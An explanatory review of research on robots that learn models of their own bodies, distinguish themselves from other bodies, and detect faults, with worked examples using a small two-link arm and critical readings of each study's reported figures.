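To train it, the researchers placed five depth cameras around an arm with four joints. A depth camera records how far away each thing in view is, and five together can give a rough three-dimensional scan. The arm moved at random while the cameras collected 7,888 scans, at about eight seconds each. The movement took about seventeen and a half hours and the training about another day, so Rao's figure of about three hours seems far too low.

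Chen and colleagues gave the program the joint angles and the cameras' positions. They also removed everything outside a fixed boundary from the scans and treated the rest as the robot. They did not provide the lengths of the links, the positions of the joints or the directions in which they turned. The network had to learn from the scans how the body's shape depended on the joint angles. In postures that were not in its training data, the predicted body was off by about 1% of the workspace, the region in which the arm operates, or a centimetre for a workspace a metre across. The network also did better than a method that returned the stored scan with the most similar joint angles, so it had done more than memorise postures.

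To make the arm touch a ball with any part of its body, the program searches for joint angles at which the network's output is zero on the ball's surface. It starts from thousands of postures, adjusts them all a little at a time, and finds a solution in about three seconds. In simulated tests with a block in the arm's way, the program produced 95 paths that its model predicted would avoid the block, and 92 of them did. Learning about the whole body also improved predictions about the end of the arm. A network that reused what the self-model had learned about the joints located the end to within about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an identical network trained only on the end.

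This model also made it possible to diagnose damage more precisely. The researchers disconnected the data cable of one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90°. A jump in prediction error showed that something had changed. The program then used the model in reverse, searching for the joint angles at which the predicted body best matched a new scan. Whatever angle the program had commanded, the best match always put that joint at about 90°, so the motor was at fault. When the researchers instead attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the angles inferred from the scan agreed with the commands, so the motors were working and the body's shape must have changed.

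The small two-link arm needs the same distinction. Its straight reach of 42 cm also fits an arm with both its old lengths and an elbow jammed at 53°, since $30 + 20\cos 53° \approx 42$. Commanding a 90° bend also reveals the jam, because the reach stays at 42 cm instead of falling to 22 or 30 cm, as it would if one link had shortened. A program that can adjust only the link lengths will miss this explanation and fit an upper arm of 42 cm and a forearm of zero.

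Chen and colleagues' program could distinguish two kinds of fault, a broken motor and a changed shape, on the assumption that only one had occurred. Within those limits, the model matched the altered body after about 50 new scans and eight minutes of retraining.

### One ordinary camera

Five calibrated depth cameras are a lot of equipment to install around a robot in a kitchen. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025) used only one ordinary colour camera, fixed a metre from an arm with four joints.

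A single picture doesn't measure depth directly, and a fixed camera never sees the far side of a motionless object. The researchers solved both problems by turning the arm's first two joints. Turning the arm's base by 30° produces the same picture as keeping the arm still and moving the camera 30° round it in the opposite direction. The program can therefore treat the pictures as views of one object from many directions, which is enough to recover its three-dimensional shape.

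For each point in space and each set of joint angles, the network has two outputs. One is a density, which is high where the robot fills the point. The other is a visibility, which is high where the camera has a clear view of it. To predict a pixel, the program follows the line of sight from the camera through that pixel, samples 64 points along it, and adds up

$$p = \sum_{k=1}^{64} d_k v_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the density at point $k$ and $v_k$ the visibility. Suppose a line of sight crosses the forearm. Points in the empty air before it have a density of 0. The first point on the forearm has a density and a visibility of 1, and the points behind that one have a visibility of 0, because the forearm's near side hides them. The sum is 1, so the pixel should show robot. If the real picture shows background there, training adjusts the network to lower the sum.

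Most of each picture was background, so early in training the network could get most pixels right by predicting that there was no robot. Sometimes it got stuck making this prediction, and the researchers had to restart the training. For the first 200 rounds, they also used only the middle of the picture, where the arm took up more of the view.

They trained and tested the network on 12,000 pictures, each 100 pixels square. The camera took each picture only when the joints had come within half a degree of their targets. Even at half a second per picture, 12,000 of them would take 100 minutes, so Columbia Engineering's description of the material as "a short video clip" understates how much there was.

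The paper also goes too far in presenting the method as free of prior knowledge about the arm's kinematics. The researchers supplied the joint angles, the camera's position and field of view, and the way the first two joints rotate, all of which the moving-viewpoint technique needs. They also painted the arm black and blue and placed it against a plain background, so that simple colour rules could turn each picture into a mask, a black-and-white image showing only the robot. From these masks, the network learned the arm's shape and how the other two joints change it. The program therefore did not learn everything by watching, but it needed no depth camera or drawing of the arm.

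The learned model was good enough to guide the arm's movements. The researchers trained a second version on masks of the arm's blue tip alone, to predict where the tip would be. Using both versions, the arm traced a spiral in the air and avoided obstacles whose positions the researchers had provided. They then fitted a bent link to imitate an arm that had buckled under too heavy a load. The camera's pictures no longer matched the predicted ones until the researchers retrained the model on pictures of the bent arm.

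Hu and colleagues had no independent scan of the real arm, so they could measure the model's errors only in 2D images. This leaves some doubt about the learned shape, because a 23 cm forearm tilted 30° towards the camera looks much like an untilted 20 cm forearm. More views reduce the ambiguity but don't guarantee correct lengths. Chen and Tan took up this problem in 2026.

### Learning to walk from a view of the floor

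A fixed camera cannot track a robot that walks out of its view. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) instead mounted a camera, pointed at the ground, on a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. The program learns how the body moves from how the floor shifts in the camera's view. For example, if the carpet's pattern moves backwards, the robot is moving forwards.

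The network takes five successive images and a command for each of the 12 motors. It predicts how far the body will shift and turn during the next step, as three numbers for position and three for orientation. The network is a forward model of the robot's dynamics, meaning how the robot moves when its legs push against the floor. It contains no explicit description of the robot's shape.

To make the robot walk, the program predicts the results of 100 possible commands at once and carries out the one that best serves the task, about five times a second. The same model worked for walking forwards and backwards and for turning either way, so the robot didn't have to relearn how its body moves for each task.

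The network started with no knowledge of the robot's body, as the paper's summary says, but its training relied on such knowledge. The robot babbled in a simulator for 100,000 steps on each of four floor textures. To build the simulated robot, the researchers used engineering drawings of the main body, weighed all the real parts, and matched the timing of the simulated motors to the real ones. A hand-written program kept the random movements within a safe and useful range. The simulator also supplied the body's true movement at each step, which the network needed as the correct answer to learn from.

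The camera improved the predictions. In simulation, the network's average error for walking forwards, in the paper's normalised units, was 0.0031 with motor commands alone, 0.0024 with motion-sensor readings added, and 0.0019 with a rug in view of the camera. The real robot also kept its course over a checkerboard floor and a carpet scattered with slippery paper, though the comparison with other methods on the real robot is based on three trials each.

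Hu and colleagues suggest that the network captures sensing delays along with the robot's weight and friction. This is the closest these robots come to modelling their computers, since a slow computer adds to the delay, though a slow camera does too.

The test with a damaged leg is more convincing than the original training. The researchers replaced the right hind leg with one whose last link they had cut in half, and the robot began to veer to the right. A second network estimated how the body had really moved from the images alone, without seeing the commands, and a large gap between the predicted and estimated movement signalled a fault. The robot then made random movements on the real floor for about half an hour, collecting 7,000 steps, and retrained its self-model on them, using the second network's estimates as the right answers. Afterwards it walked forwards again. The second network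 had learned in the simulator, but nobody gave the program a drawing or simulation of the shortened leg, so it had to learn the effects of the damage from the robot's own experience.

### Bodies without joint angles

A list of joint angles describes the whole posture of a rigid arm. A soft, air-powered robotic hand bends all along its fingers, so no short list of angles describes its posture, and there is no obvious place to put a sensor. In *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (*Nature*, 2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues did without joint readings.

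Their network learns how each point of the body moves when the commands change slightly. A table of such sensitivities is a Jacobian, and a Jacobian field gives every point in space its own table. If $I$ is the current camera image and $\delta u$ is a small change in the commands, then the point $x$ moves by

$$\delta x = J(x, I)\,\delta u.$$

When the undamaged two-link arm is held straight, turning its shoulder by 1° raises the hand, 50 cm away, by 0.87 cm, while turning its elbow by 1° raises the hand by 0.35 cm. A point halfway along the upper arm rises 0.26 cm when the shoulder turns 1° and does not move when the elbow turns. These sensitivities show which motor moves which part of the body. The controller can also use them to work out that turning either the elbow by 2° or the shoulder by 0.8° would raise the hand 0.7 cm.

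An earlier version of the paper, *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (2024), describes the training. Twelve depth cameras filmed each robot for two to three hours while it carried out random commands. In each round, the program took an image from one camera and inferred the body's shape and its Jacobian field. It then predicted how the image from another camera would change when the commands changed. Existing software measured the actual change, and the program adjusted the network to reduce the difference between the two.

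Li and colleagues trained the network using twelve cameras with known positions, a record of the commands, and a safe range for each command. They used existing software to separate the robot from its background, then varied the background to make the network less sensitive to it. The network learned the shape of the body and which commands moved which parts. After training, it needs only one camera. MIT's *Robot, know thyself* says that the entire system relies on a single camera, which is true of how the robot operates but not of how it learned.

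The method worked on four very different machines. One was a commercial hand with 16 joints, which could close into a fist with errors of less than 3° per joint and 4 mm per fingertip. The researchers used the hand's accurate joint sensors only to check the result. Another was a $270 self-assembly arm with a good deal of play in its motors. It drew a square and the letters "MIT" in the air with an average error below 6 mm, although its training had not included these movements. In these tests, a person first operated the robot by remote control and the program then reproduced the movement from a video of it, so the robots did not work out the movements for themselves.

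Li and colleagues also glued a rod carrying 350 g of weights to a soft platform, which made it lean visibly. Without any retraining, the controller brought the platform to its target with an error of 7.3 mm. This recovery differs from that of the robot with the cut leg because the platform's self-model didn't change. The controller takes a new image about 12 times a second and corrects the position it finds, so it can make up for a poor prediction at the next step.

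A camera that watches a walking robot may not show whether a foot is touching the ground or hovering just above it. The same command to the leg will push the body forward in one case and do almost nothing in the other, so the robot can't reliably predict the command's effect from the image alone. Li and colleagues suggest adding touch sensors.

### Faults outside the model

Few working robots update their body models in any of these ways. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues report in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) that designers typically train a humanoid's models before delivery and then freeze them, although its parts will wear, its sensors will drift and maintenance will change its body. Hu gives Columbia Engineering the example of a household robot that bends its arm on furniture, detects the damage and keeps working.

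A robot that does update its model can still attribute an error to the wrong part. The small arm's program treats the camera's readings as correct. Suppose the arm is undamaged but a knock moves the camera back, so every distance now reads 16% short. The straight reach reads 42 cm and the bent pose 25.2 cm. The program will calculate lengths of 25.2 cm for the upper arm and 16.8 cm for the forearm, which will fit every later reading perfectly.

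The arm may keep working. If it finds its targets with the same camera, their distances will be too short by the same 16%, so the two errors will cancel and the program will calculate the right joint angles. The mistake will show only when somebody gives the arm a target measured with a ruler. To detect it sooner, the program would need to include the hypothesis that the camera had moved, and to have a reading that depended differently on the camera's position and the arm's lengths.

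None of these self-models includes the computer, either. The researchers bent and cut links, unplugged a motor and added weights, but they did not alter the processors. If the legged robot's processor slowed down, the retraining that worked for the cut leg might well restore accurate predictions, but the self-model would then wrongly represent the body as responding more slowly.

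## Can a robot pick out its own body among others?

A second, identical arm stands beside the small two-link arm, in view of the same camera. The first arm's program calculates the lengths of its links from its hand's reach in two poses, so it must measure the right hand. Suppose it measures the neighbour's hand by mistake, while the neighbour keeps its elbow straight. The camera reads 50 cm both when the first arm's elbow is straight and when it is at 90°, so the program calculates an upper arm of 50 cm and no forearm.

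To learn its limb lengths, a robot has to know which body to watch. It could find its own body by predicting where its hand should be and checking which hand is there, but that prediction requires the lengths it is trying to learn. So it seems to need a model of its body before it can learn one.

Picking out a body takes much less knowledge than modelling one. Babies seem to do it using the timing and direction of their kicks. Robots, though, don't appear to learn to do this as a by-product of other training. Many learn to turn camera images and joint readings directly into movements, but *Raising Body Ownership in End-to-End Visuomotor Policy Learning via Robot-Centric Pooling* (2024) notes that such training had yet to produce self-recognition by itself. The robots that can recognise their own bodies have programs designed for the purpose.

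### Three explanations for a movement

An early program of this kind ran on Nico, a humanoid upper body with the proportions of a one-year-old. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) reduced the problem to two yes-or-no facts. About nine times a second, the program checked whether the arm's motors were running and whether the object in view was moving.

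For each object, the program compared three explanations. If the object was inanimate, any motion was noise or a fall. If it was the robot, its motion should go with the motors. If it was somebody else, its motion should go with that person's muscles, which the robot can't sense, so the program had to infer when they were active. The probability of the observed motion if the object is the robot is

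$$\prod_t P(m_t \mid \phi_t),$$

where $m_t$ records whether the object moved at time $t$ and $\phi_t$ whether the motors ran.

After learning, the program put the chance of seeing its arm move at 0.73 when the motors were running and 0.11 when they were not. For inanimate objects, the chance was 0.02. Suppose something moves for ten checks in a row while the motors are still. The probability of this is $0.11^{10}$, or about 3 in ten billion, if the object is the robot itself, and roughly 1% if it is somebody else, assuming people start and stop about as often as the robot does. The "somebody else" explanation therefore fits far better.

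The program learned these numbers without labels. It started with every probability at 0.5 and watched for four minutes, with no mirror, while students sometimes passed in the hall. It weighted each object's contribution to the "self" numbers by its current estimate of the probability that the object was the robot. A slightly better guess about which object was the arm gave slightly better numbers, which improved the next guess, so the program could learn both together.

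Gold and Scassellati then held the numbers constant and placed Nico at a mirror. After one complete arm movement, the program classified the reflection as "self". It classified one of the researchers as "somebody else", whether he was juggling or sitting and checking his watch. Both results held in all 20 repetitions. They published a fuller study in 2009. *Self-detection in robots* (Stoytchev, 2011) reports that the method still worked when a person mimicked the robot.

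The program identified only an arm, because its vision software ignored anything that hadn't moved since the start. Nico also didn't take the whole mark test, since it never had to use the reflection to find a spot on its own body. Gold and Scassellati acknowledge this, but doubt that this step would be very hard to add.

Stoytchev used a more specific cue, the delay between a command and the movement that follows. His robot arm carried six coloured markers and made random movements while the program learned its usual delay. A marker then counted as part of the arm only if it usually moved at that delay after a command and if, when it moved, a command had usually come just before. The second condition rules out something like a curtain flapping in a draught, which moves after nearly every command but also at many other times. The program kept a running estimate for each marker, so it could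 still treat a marker as its own after the arm stopped.

### At a mirror with no preparation

Nico's program detected only whether something moved, not where it should go. In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) wanted a robot that could also learn where its hand would appear. They had TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, wave its hand left and right in front of a full-length mirror. The robot paused at random so that nothing else could match its movement just by keeping a rhythm.

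At first the program couldn't predict where the reflected hand would be. It collected up to 200 examples, which took no more than 20 seconds, and trained a small network to predict the hand's place in the picture from the joint angles. If the predictions were then accurate, the probability that the hand was the robot's own rose. The researchers tried ten positions in front of the mirror, ten times each, and the program recognised the reflection every time.

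Lanillos and colleagues also had TIAGo face a similar robot running the same routine. The two robots' pauses differed, so the program couldn't learn a reliable link between TIAGo's joints and the other robot's hand, and it classified the hand as "not me". The result was the same when a person tried to copy TIAGo's movements. The researchers expect the program to classify a perfectly synchronised copy as "me", as the rubber hand experiments would suggest.

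Before the program saw the mirror, it had learned how moving its hand left or right changed the picture, and it used this to choose which examples to learn from. It could handle only one moving thing at a time. If the robot and a person had both waved in the same view, it would have had no way to tell them apart.

### Matching a posture to an outline

In 2026, Chen, Gao and colleagues studied this problem with a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 m tall with 29 joints. A fixed colour camera stood about two metres in front of it. The 25,667 real frames came from recordings with both the robot and a person in view. A further 9,000 frames were simulated and showed two identical humanoids.

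Their program compares the robot's posture with the outlines of the bodies in a picture taken at the same moment, without looking for movement. If the joint readings correspond to a raised left arm, one of the two outlines should show a raised left arm. But the program can't recognize a raised left arm in an outline until it has been trained.

An existing program, Segment Anything Model 3, draws the two outlines. The researchers then shift and rescale each one to a standard place and size, so that the robot can't be identified by where it stands. One network turns the joint angles and the robot's heading into a list of 16 numbers, and another turns each outline into a list of the same length. Multiplying the posture list and an outline list item by item and adding up the results gives a similarity score, which training should make high when the posture and outline belong together.

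The program doesn't know which outline to train on, so it blends both, giving more weight to the one with the higher score. With scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the weight on outline $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k/0.003}}{e^{s_1/0.003}+e^{s_2/0.003}}.$$

The tiny divisor makes this close to an outright choice. Scores of 0.80 and 0.79 produce weights of about 0.97 and 0.03.

Training then compares frames from different moments, 32 at a time. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the joint readings of frame $i$ and the blended outline of frame $j$. The penalty for frame $i$ is

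$$-\ln\frac{e^{S_{ii}/0.01}}{\sum_{j=1}^{32}e^{S_{ij}/0.01}}.$$

If the readings match all 32 outlines equally well, the penalty is $\ln 32$, or about 3.5. If they score 0.80 with the outline from their own frame and 0.75 with each of the others, the penalty falls to about 0.2. This is contrastive training, in which a network learns to score true pairs above false ones.

A network that always picked the person could not lower this penalty much. You can't tell from the person's posture in a frame whether the robot's arm was up, so matching the frame to the right one of the 32 sets of joint readings requires the robot's own outline. Nobody labels the robot, but the program has what amounts to a label, because the researchers know that one of the two bodies in each frame produced the readings and that a body from another moment probably had a different posture. The second assumption fails if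 the robot stands still for much of the recording.

The trained program chose correctly in 99.69% of frames with a person present, and its accuracy was 99.50% in the simulated test, where both outlines came from the same kind of robot. The first result alone wouldn't prove that the program was matching postures, because only robot outlines ever fit the readings during training, so the network might have learned to prefer anything robot-shaped. The simulated test rules this out, because both outlines were robot-shaped.

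The real-world figure is probably slightly too high, because it is the score of the best of several versions of the program on the same frames used to compare them. Accuracy fell to 75% with lists of 8 numbers instead of 16, and to 69% when the weights were nearly even. It was 93% with 32 numbers and back to 99% with 64. This odd pattern suggests that the method needs careful tuning.

The program matches postures, so it can identify a robot that is standing still if the robot moved enough during training. It would have more trouble telling apart identical robots that hold the same pose and face the same way, because it discards position and would have almost no information left to distinguish them. The simulated robots were easier to tell apart because they took up unrelated postures.

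### Vision-language models on the same task

Chen, Gao and colleagues also tried vision-language models, general-purpose systems that take in pictures and text, and described their results as "marginally above chance". But one model scored 77%, well above the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates. Someone guessing on 100 separate frames would get 77 right less than once in a million tries, so the model evidently had some useful cue. It was still wrong in nearly a quarter of frames, compared with about three in a thousand for the trained program. That difference supports learning the match from experience, without any need to understate the model's score.

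General-purpose models have had mixed results in other tests. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) gave each model control of a body in a simulated room. The model had to find the cube that matched its body's colour, but it could see that colour only in a mirror it hadn't been told about. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 90% of episodes, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71% and Ministral 3 14B in under 10%. The error margins imply only about 21 episodes per model, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is too wide to be due to chance.

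Gemma 4 26B had the mirror in view in every episode but chose the right cube only 57% of the time. In 62% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for itself before it had seen the mirror, so its statements about itself are poor evidence of what it had worked out. This version of the task is easier than the humanoid's in one respect, because there is no second body in the room. A model can succeed by assuming that the figure in the mirror is its own, without checking whether the figure moves when the model does.

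In a purer test, the player of a video game sees several pieces and has to find out which one responds to the controls. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, 124 people did this almost as efficiently as possible, while well-known deep reinforcement learning programs, which can master far more complicated games, were much less efficient. *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was nearly optimal at a similar task on a grid under some conditions, but not all.

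### From picking a body to modelling it

The humanoid's program chooses an outline in each frame, then uses those outlines to train a model of the space the robot's body fills. If it chooses the wrong outline, it trains the model on another body's shape.

To see how much this matters, Chen, Gao and colleagues swapped in the wrong body in some training frames. They then measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 95 would score about 0.905. With the program's own choices, the overlap was 0.902. As the share of frames with the wrong body increased, the model began to predict body parts where the robot had none. When only half the choices were correct, the overlap was 0.107.

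Part of that collapse may come from the scoring. Training pushes the model's prediction for each pixel towards the average of the outlines it has seen. For a pixel covered only by the robot, that average is 0.9 if 90% of the choices are correct, but 0.5 if half are. The cut-off for counting a pixel as robot was also 0.5, so a model trained on a fifty-fifty mixture could contain a faint version of the right body and still score very badly. Either way, the model would be of little use for steering an arm.

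Using the model trained on the program's own choices, the robot reached targets on a table in 44 of 50 trials. In a harder task, it had to put its left hand through a 20 cm round hole in a board between it and the target, without any part of its body hitting the board. It succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%.

Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest that telling self from other before learning a detailed body model may be a general principle, since infants seem to develop in that order too. Their experiment can't show this, because they built the program to work in that order. Gold and Scassellati's program improved its guess about what was itself and its much simpler model at the same time, so not every learner has to follow that order.

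The setup also made the humanoid's task much easier. The robot saw itself through a fixed camera in front of it, at a known distance, whereas a robot at work would usually have to rely on cameras in its head. The program was given ready-made outlines, always exactly two, one of which was the robot's. The program always picks one, so if the robot walked out of view, the program would identify the remaining outline as the robot's. Nico's program, by contrast, could answer that nothing in view was the robot.

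These robots matched joint angles, motor activity and pictures, so none of them had to find its own computer. The same method could be applied to hardware. In the two-box test, the arm's program could record how hard it is planning and pick the box that warms up after its own bouts of planning, but not after bouts recorded at other times. It could pass the test this way without representing that it depends on the box.

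## How accurate are learned body models, and can the robot tell when they are wrong?

Even a program that observes the right body can learn a faulty model of it. Suppose the program for the small two-link arm has learned a forearm length of 22 cm when the true length is 20 cm. To press a button, it finds joint angles that put the predicted hand exactly on the button, but the real hand stops 2 cm short.

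The in-model residual is the distance between the predicted hand and the target. It measures only how well the program's search worked, so it can be zero even when the real hand misses the target. Another common measure is image fit, which is how closely the model's predicted pictures match the camera's. Neither measures how far the real hand is from the target, which requires a ruler or some other independent measurement.

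### Two models of one arm

Chen and Tan showed how much these measures can differ. Their self-model represents a robot's surface as thousands of small coloured blobs, each attached to one rigid part. Turning a joint rotates all the blobs beyond it around a line called the joint's axis. The axes therefore determine both the predicted picture and the predicted position of the hand.

The researchers found the joint axes of a simulated seven-joint arm in two ways. In one, a program adjusted each axis until the predicted pictures matched the camera's. In the other, it calculated the axes from measurements of the hand's position and orientation. When one joint turns and the others stay still, the hand moves in a circle around that joint's axis, so 6 to 12 measurements per joint were enough. The researchers then put each set of axes into the same model, with the same blobs and cameras.

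They scored the pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared pixel error}),$$

so a higher score is better. Against a white background, the model with measured axes scored 0.55 dB higher, which corresponds to about 12% less squared error. Against a black background, the model with image-fitted axes scored 0.19 dB higher, though neither model had changed. But over 200 postures, the image-fitted axes put the predicted hand an average of 34.19 mm from its true position, compared with 2.49 mm for the measured axes.

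The in-model residual didn't show the difference either. For 200 targets in front of the arm, the program found joint angles that put each model's predicted hand within about 0.03 mm of the target on average. When the simulated arm carried out the commands, it missed by an average of 7.6 mm with the image-fitted axes and 2.3 mm with the measured ones, which did better on every target. In a simulated four-legged robot, the residual was smaller for the worse model. With that model, the robot's feet missed their intended positions by a median of 79 mm while walking, compared with 8 mm with the better one. A good search can bring the residual close to zero in almost any model, so a small residual isn't evidence that the model is right.

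The arm's image-fitted axes were not wildly wrong. On average they were 7.5 mm out of place and tilted by about half a degree. But the effect of a misplaced axis grows as the joint turns. If an axis is parallel to the true one but a distance $d$ away, turning the joint by an angle $\theta$ puts the predicted hand off by

$$2d\sin(\theta/2).$$

A joint axis misplaced by 7.5 mm causes an error of 1.3 mm after a turn of 10° and 10.6 mm after 90°, and the errors from seven joints can add up. In a picture 400 pixels wide that covers two metres, 1.3 mm is only about a quarter of a pixel. The reaching errors were probably smaller because the targets lay in a box half a metre across, while the 200 test postures covered the joints' full range.

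### Different bodies, same pictures

More pictures won't always correct such errors, because different bodies can look the same, like the tilted forearm and the shorter untilted one. Let $f(u;w)$ be the reading that a body with measurements $w$ gives after a command $u$. If

$$f(u;w) = f(u;w')$$

for every command the robot tries, no amount of data from those commands can show whether the body's measurements are $w$ or $w'$. A body parameter is identifiable if the readings can settle its value.

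The sixth link of the simulated arm is nearly a plain cylinder. When it turns about its own axis, its outline and almost all its pixels stay the same, so the pictures give little evidence of whether it has turned. Chen and Tan solved this by having an operator describe the part so existing software could mark it in the pictures. A stripe painted along the cylinder should also work. *BendGS* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with a flexible robot that bends when motors pull its tendons. Cameras can't detect a plain cylindrical body twisting, so its model assumes the body doesn't twist.

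A less accurate body model can also match pictures better. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained the part of their model that reconstructs the robot's current shape both with and without depth measurements. Leaving out depth improved the picture score from 26.66 to 27.52 dB but increased the error at the robot's tip from 0.62 to 4.46 mm. Without depth measurements, about a quarter of the reconstructed surface points were more than 6 mm inside the true surface. Similarly, for three of the twelve joints in Chen and Tan's four-legged robot, the axes fitted to images matched the pictures better than the true axes did, so further training on those pictures would not have corrected them.

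Enough measurements of the hand can remove the ambiguity. Chen and Tan counted how many a program needs to work out all the axes of a seven-jointed arm at once. Each axis takes four numbers, two for direction and two for position, which makes 28. The arm's placement relative to the measuring system takes another six, as does the marker's placement on the hand. Six of these 40 numbers only describe the choice of coordinates and affect no reading, which leaves 34. Each measurement of the hand's position and orientation supplies at most six numbers, so the program needs at least six. In a simulation without noise, four measurements left a median error of 42 mm, while eight reduced it to about a hundredth of a millimetre. With simulated measurement errors of 1 mm and 0.25°, even 16 measurements left an error of 2.7 mm.

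### Accuracy on real robots

Chen and Tan also compared their learned model of a real six-jointed arm with the manufacturer's model, after calibrating both against the same camera measurements. At 15 test positions, the learned model had a median error of 6.4 mm, against 11.7 mm for the manufacturer's, and it was more accurate at 13 of them. The researchers had to give the learned model the order of the joints, the camera positions and measurements of the hand.

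However, when the arm reached for targets without correcting itself on the way, the median miss was smaller with the manufacturer's model (4.8 mm) than with the learned one (6.0 mm). This comparison covers only the 12 targets for which both models produced a plan, and the two models used different search programs, so it isn't clear which would be better for reaching in general. When a camera tracked the hand and the program corrected the hand's position, the learned model's median miss fell from 6.2 to 4.3 mm.

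An error in millimetres is hard to judge without knowing how far the robot moved. On their real flexible robot, Lee and colleagues predicted the tip's next position with an average error of 3.76 mm. But the tip moved only 4.52 mm on average, so predicting no movement would have been nearly as good. The model was more useful for movements above 5.1 mm, where its error was 4.4 mm, compared with 8.0 mm for predicting no movement.

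A cluttered background makes it harder for a robot to pick out its own body in a camera image. The one-camera self-model that Hu, Lin and Lipson published in 2025 relied on a painted arm and a plain background. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) tested that model's colour rules on a 3D-printed arm with leaves, pigeons or a laboratory behind it. The shapes the rules picked out scored only 0.15 to 0.25 for overlap with the robot's true outline, where 1 is a perfect match. A network trained to separate the robot from its background did much better, scoring 0.67 to 0.71, but still made many mistakes.

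Rezvani and colleagues also added blur, black and white specks, or random changes in brightness to the pictures. Each kind of noise increased the error in the learned shape three- to fivefold. After filtering, their system's error was 0.0054 to 0.0059, compared with 0.0061 to 0.0064 for the earlier method with the same filters, so the filters seem to account for most of the recovery. A method that just returned the stored shape from the most similar posture had an error of 0.010. The researchers added one known kind of noise at a time and chose a filter to suit it, so a robot with a dusty lens and a shaking camera might do worse. They also measured masks and shape, not where the real hand went.

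### What the readings leave out

A learner can model only what affects its sensory input. If a camera takes each picture after the arm has come to rest, a heavy forearm and a light one of the same shape will look almost identical, so the program can't learn the forearm's mass from the pictures. In Chen and Tan's walking tests, the simulator supplied the robot's mass and inertia. The humanoid self-model of Chen, Gao and colleagues outputs only which points the body fills and whether the camera can see them. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that many self-models cover only the robot's state variables or a simplified description of its geometry.

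These models usually leave out wear and heat too. Gears loosen over months, but the robot may collect all its training data in a day. A motor that weakens as it warms up may still bring the arm to the same resting posture, so a picture of the arm at rest may not show the change. The picture also shows nothing about the computer's memory or power supply. Even a change that does appear in the readings, such as the lag from a hot motor, will be fitted as noise or altered geometry if the model has no term for delay.

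*Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) tested learned models that help control a vehicle and are given values for its mass and thrust. When those values were wrong in either direction, one model succeeded less than half as often as it did with correct values. Its median prediction error was lower in the direction where it succeeded less often, but its largest errors were greater there, so a few very bad predictions may have mattered more than the typical one.

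### Noticing a fault

A jump in prediction error can reveal damage, as it did for the arm with the disconnected motor, but the size of the error is not always a good warning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Uncertain Is My Action?* that a fault that makes a robot move less than commanded can reduce the prediction error, because smaller movements are easier to predict. Their program instead looks for errors in the directions that a particular fault would cause.

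For example, suppose the small arm's shoulder has slipped by an unknown angle $\delta$, and its joint sensor doesn't register the slip. If the arm is straight, the slip moves the hand sideways by about 50 cm for each radian. Let $J_t$ be this sideways shift per radian and $r_t$ the sideways error that the camera measures at time $t$. If all the readings are equally reliable, the best estimate of the slip is

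$$\hat\delta = \frac{\sum_t J_t r_t}{\sum_t J_t^2}.$$

Sideways errors of 1.9, 1.5 and 1.8 cm give an estimated shoulder slip of 0.035 radians, or about 2°. The calculation ignores errors along the arm, which a small shoulder slip would not cause. Random sideways errors tend to cancel out.

On a real arm, the full method found an offset in the base joint that no joint sensor had registered. Correcting for it reduced the reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm. In simulation, the method raised the success rate from 65% to 86% in a pushing task, but only from 38% to 43% in a harder task with a cube. The researchers have to specify the possible kinds of fault in advance. The method also can't detect a fault smaller than the ordinary variation between sessions, however many runs it combines, unless it has fault-free data from the same session for comparison.

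Some faults show only when the robot moves. In *AI Space Cortex* (2025), researchers introduced a 30° error into the wrist of an arm for delivering samples on space missions. The error was undetectable in the arm's resting position. After the system detected it, recalibration with printed tags that a camera could locate took 31 minutes of a 39-minute test.

### A body model that can return "unknown"

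Most of these self-models make a prediction for any posture, even one unlike any the robot has tried. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes KnowBody, a system whose body model returns "unknown" when it lacks evidence. GPT-6, a vision-language model whose weights stay fixed, chooses the movements of a real arm. The body model is a separate set of records, such as how the wrist camera's view shifts when the hand moves and where the fingertips are relative to the hand. Each record includes its source and the conditions in which it applies. The records start from the arm's known joint structure, separate measurements of its geometry and one recording of the arm putting bread in a basket.

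The records also have version numbers, because correcting one can invalidate rules that depend on it. Suppose KnowBody has learned that a push moves an apple only if the calculated gap between fingertip and apple is less than 5 mm. If the finger turns out to be 5 mm longer than recorded, the correct threshold is zero, meaning the finger has to touch the apple. KnowBody stops using the affected rule, recalculates it from the original recordings, and tests it in new trials before using it again.

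With no learning between trials, KnowBody completed 12 of 16 trials, compared with 4 of 16 for the same GPT-6 model running in OpenAI's ordinary Codex software. KnowBody put a toy duck in a box four times out of four (Codex did so once), pushed an apple to its target three times (Codex twice), wrote a digit three times (Codex once) and poured water twice (Codex never). If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time. But KnowBody differs from Codex in several ways, including a separate check on whether the task is finished, so the result doesn't show how much the body model contributed.

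Lou and colleagues then let the system keep what it learned between trials. Depending on the task, it needed 29% to 53% fewer decisions for its fifth success than for its first. For pouring, the number fell from 71 to 48. These figures leave out failed attempts, and the researchers report no comparable series of trials with learning switched off, so some of the improvement may be luck.

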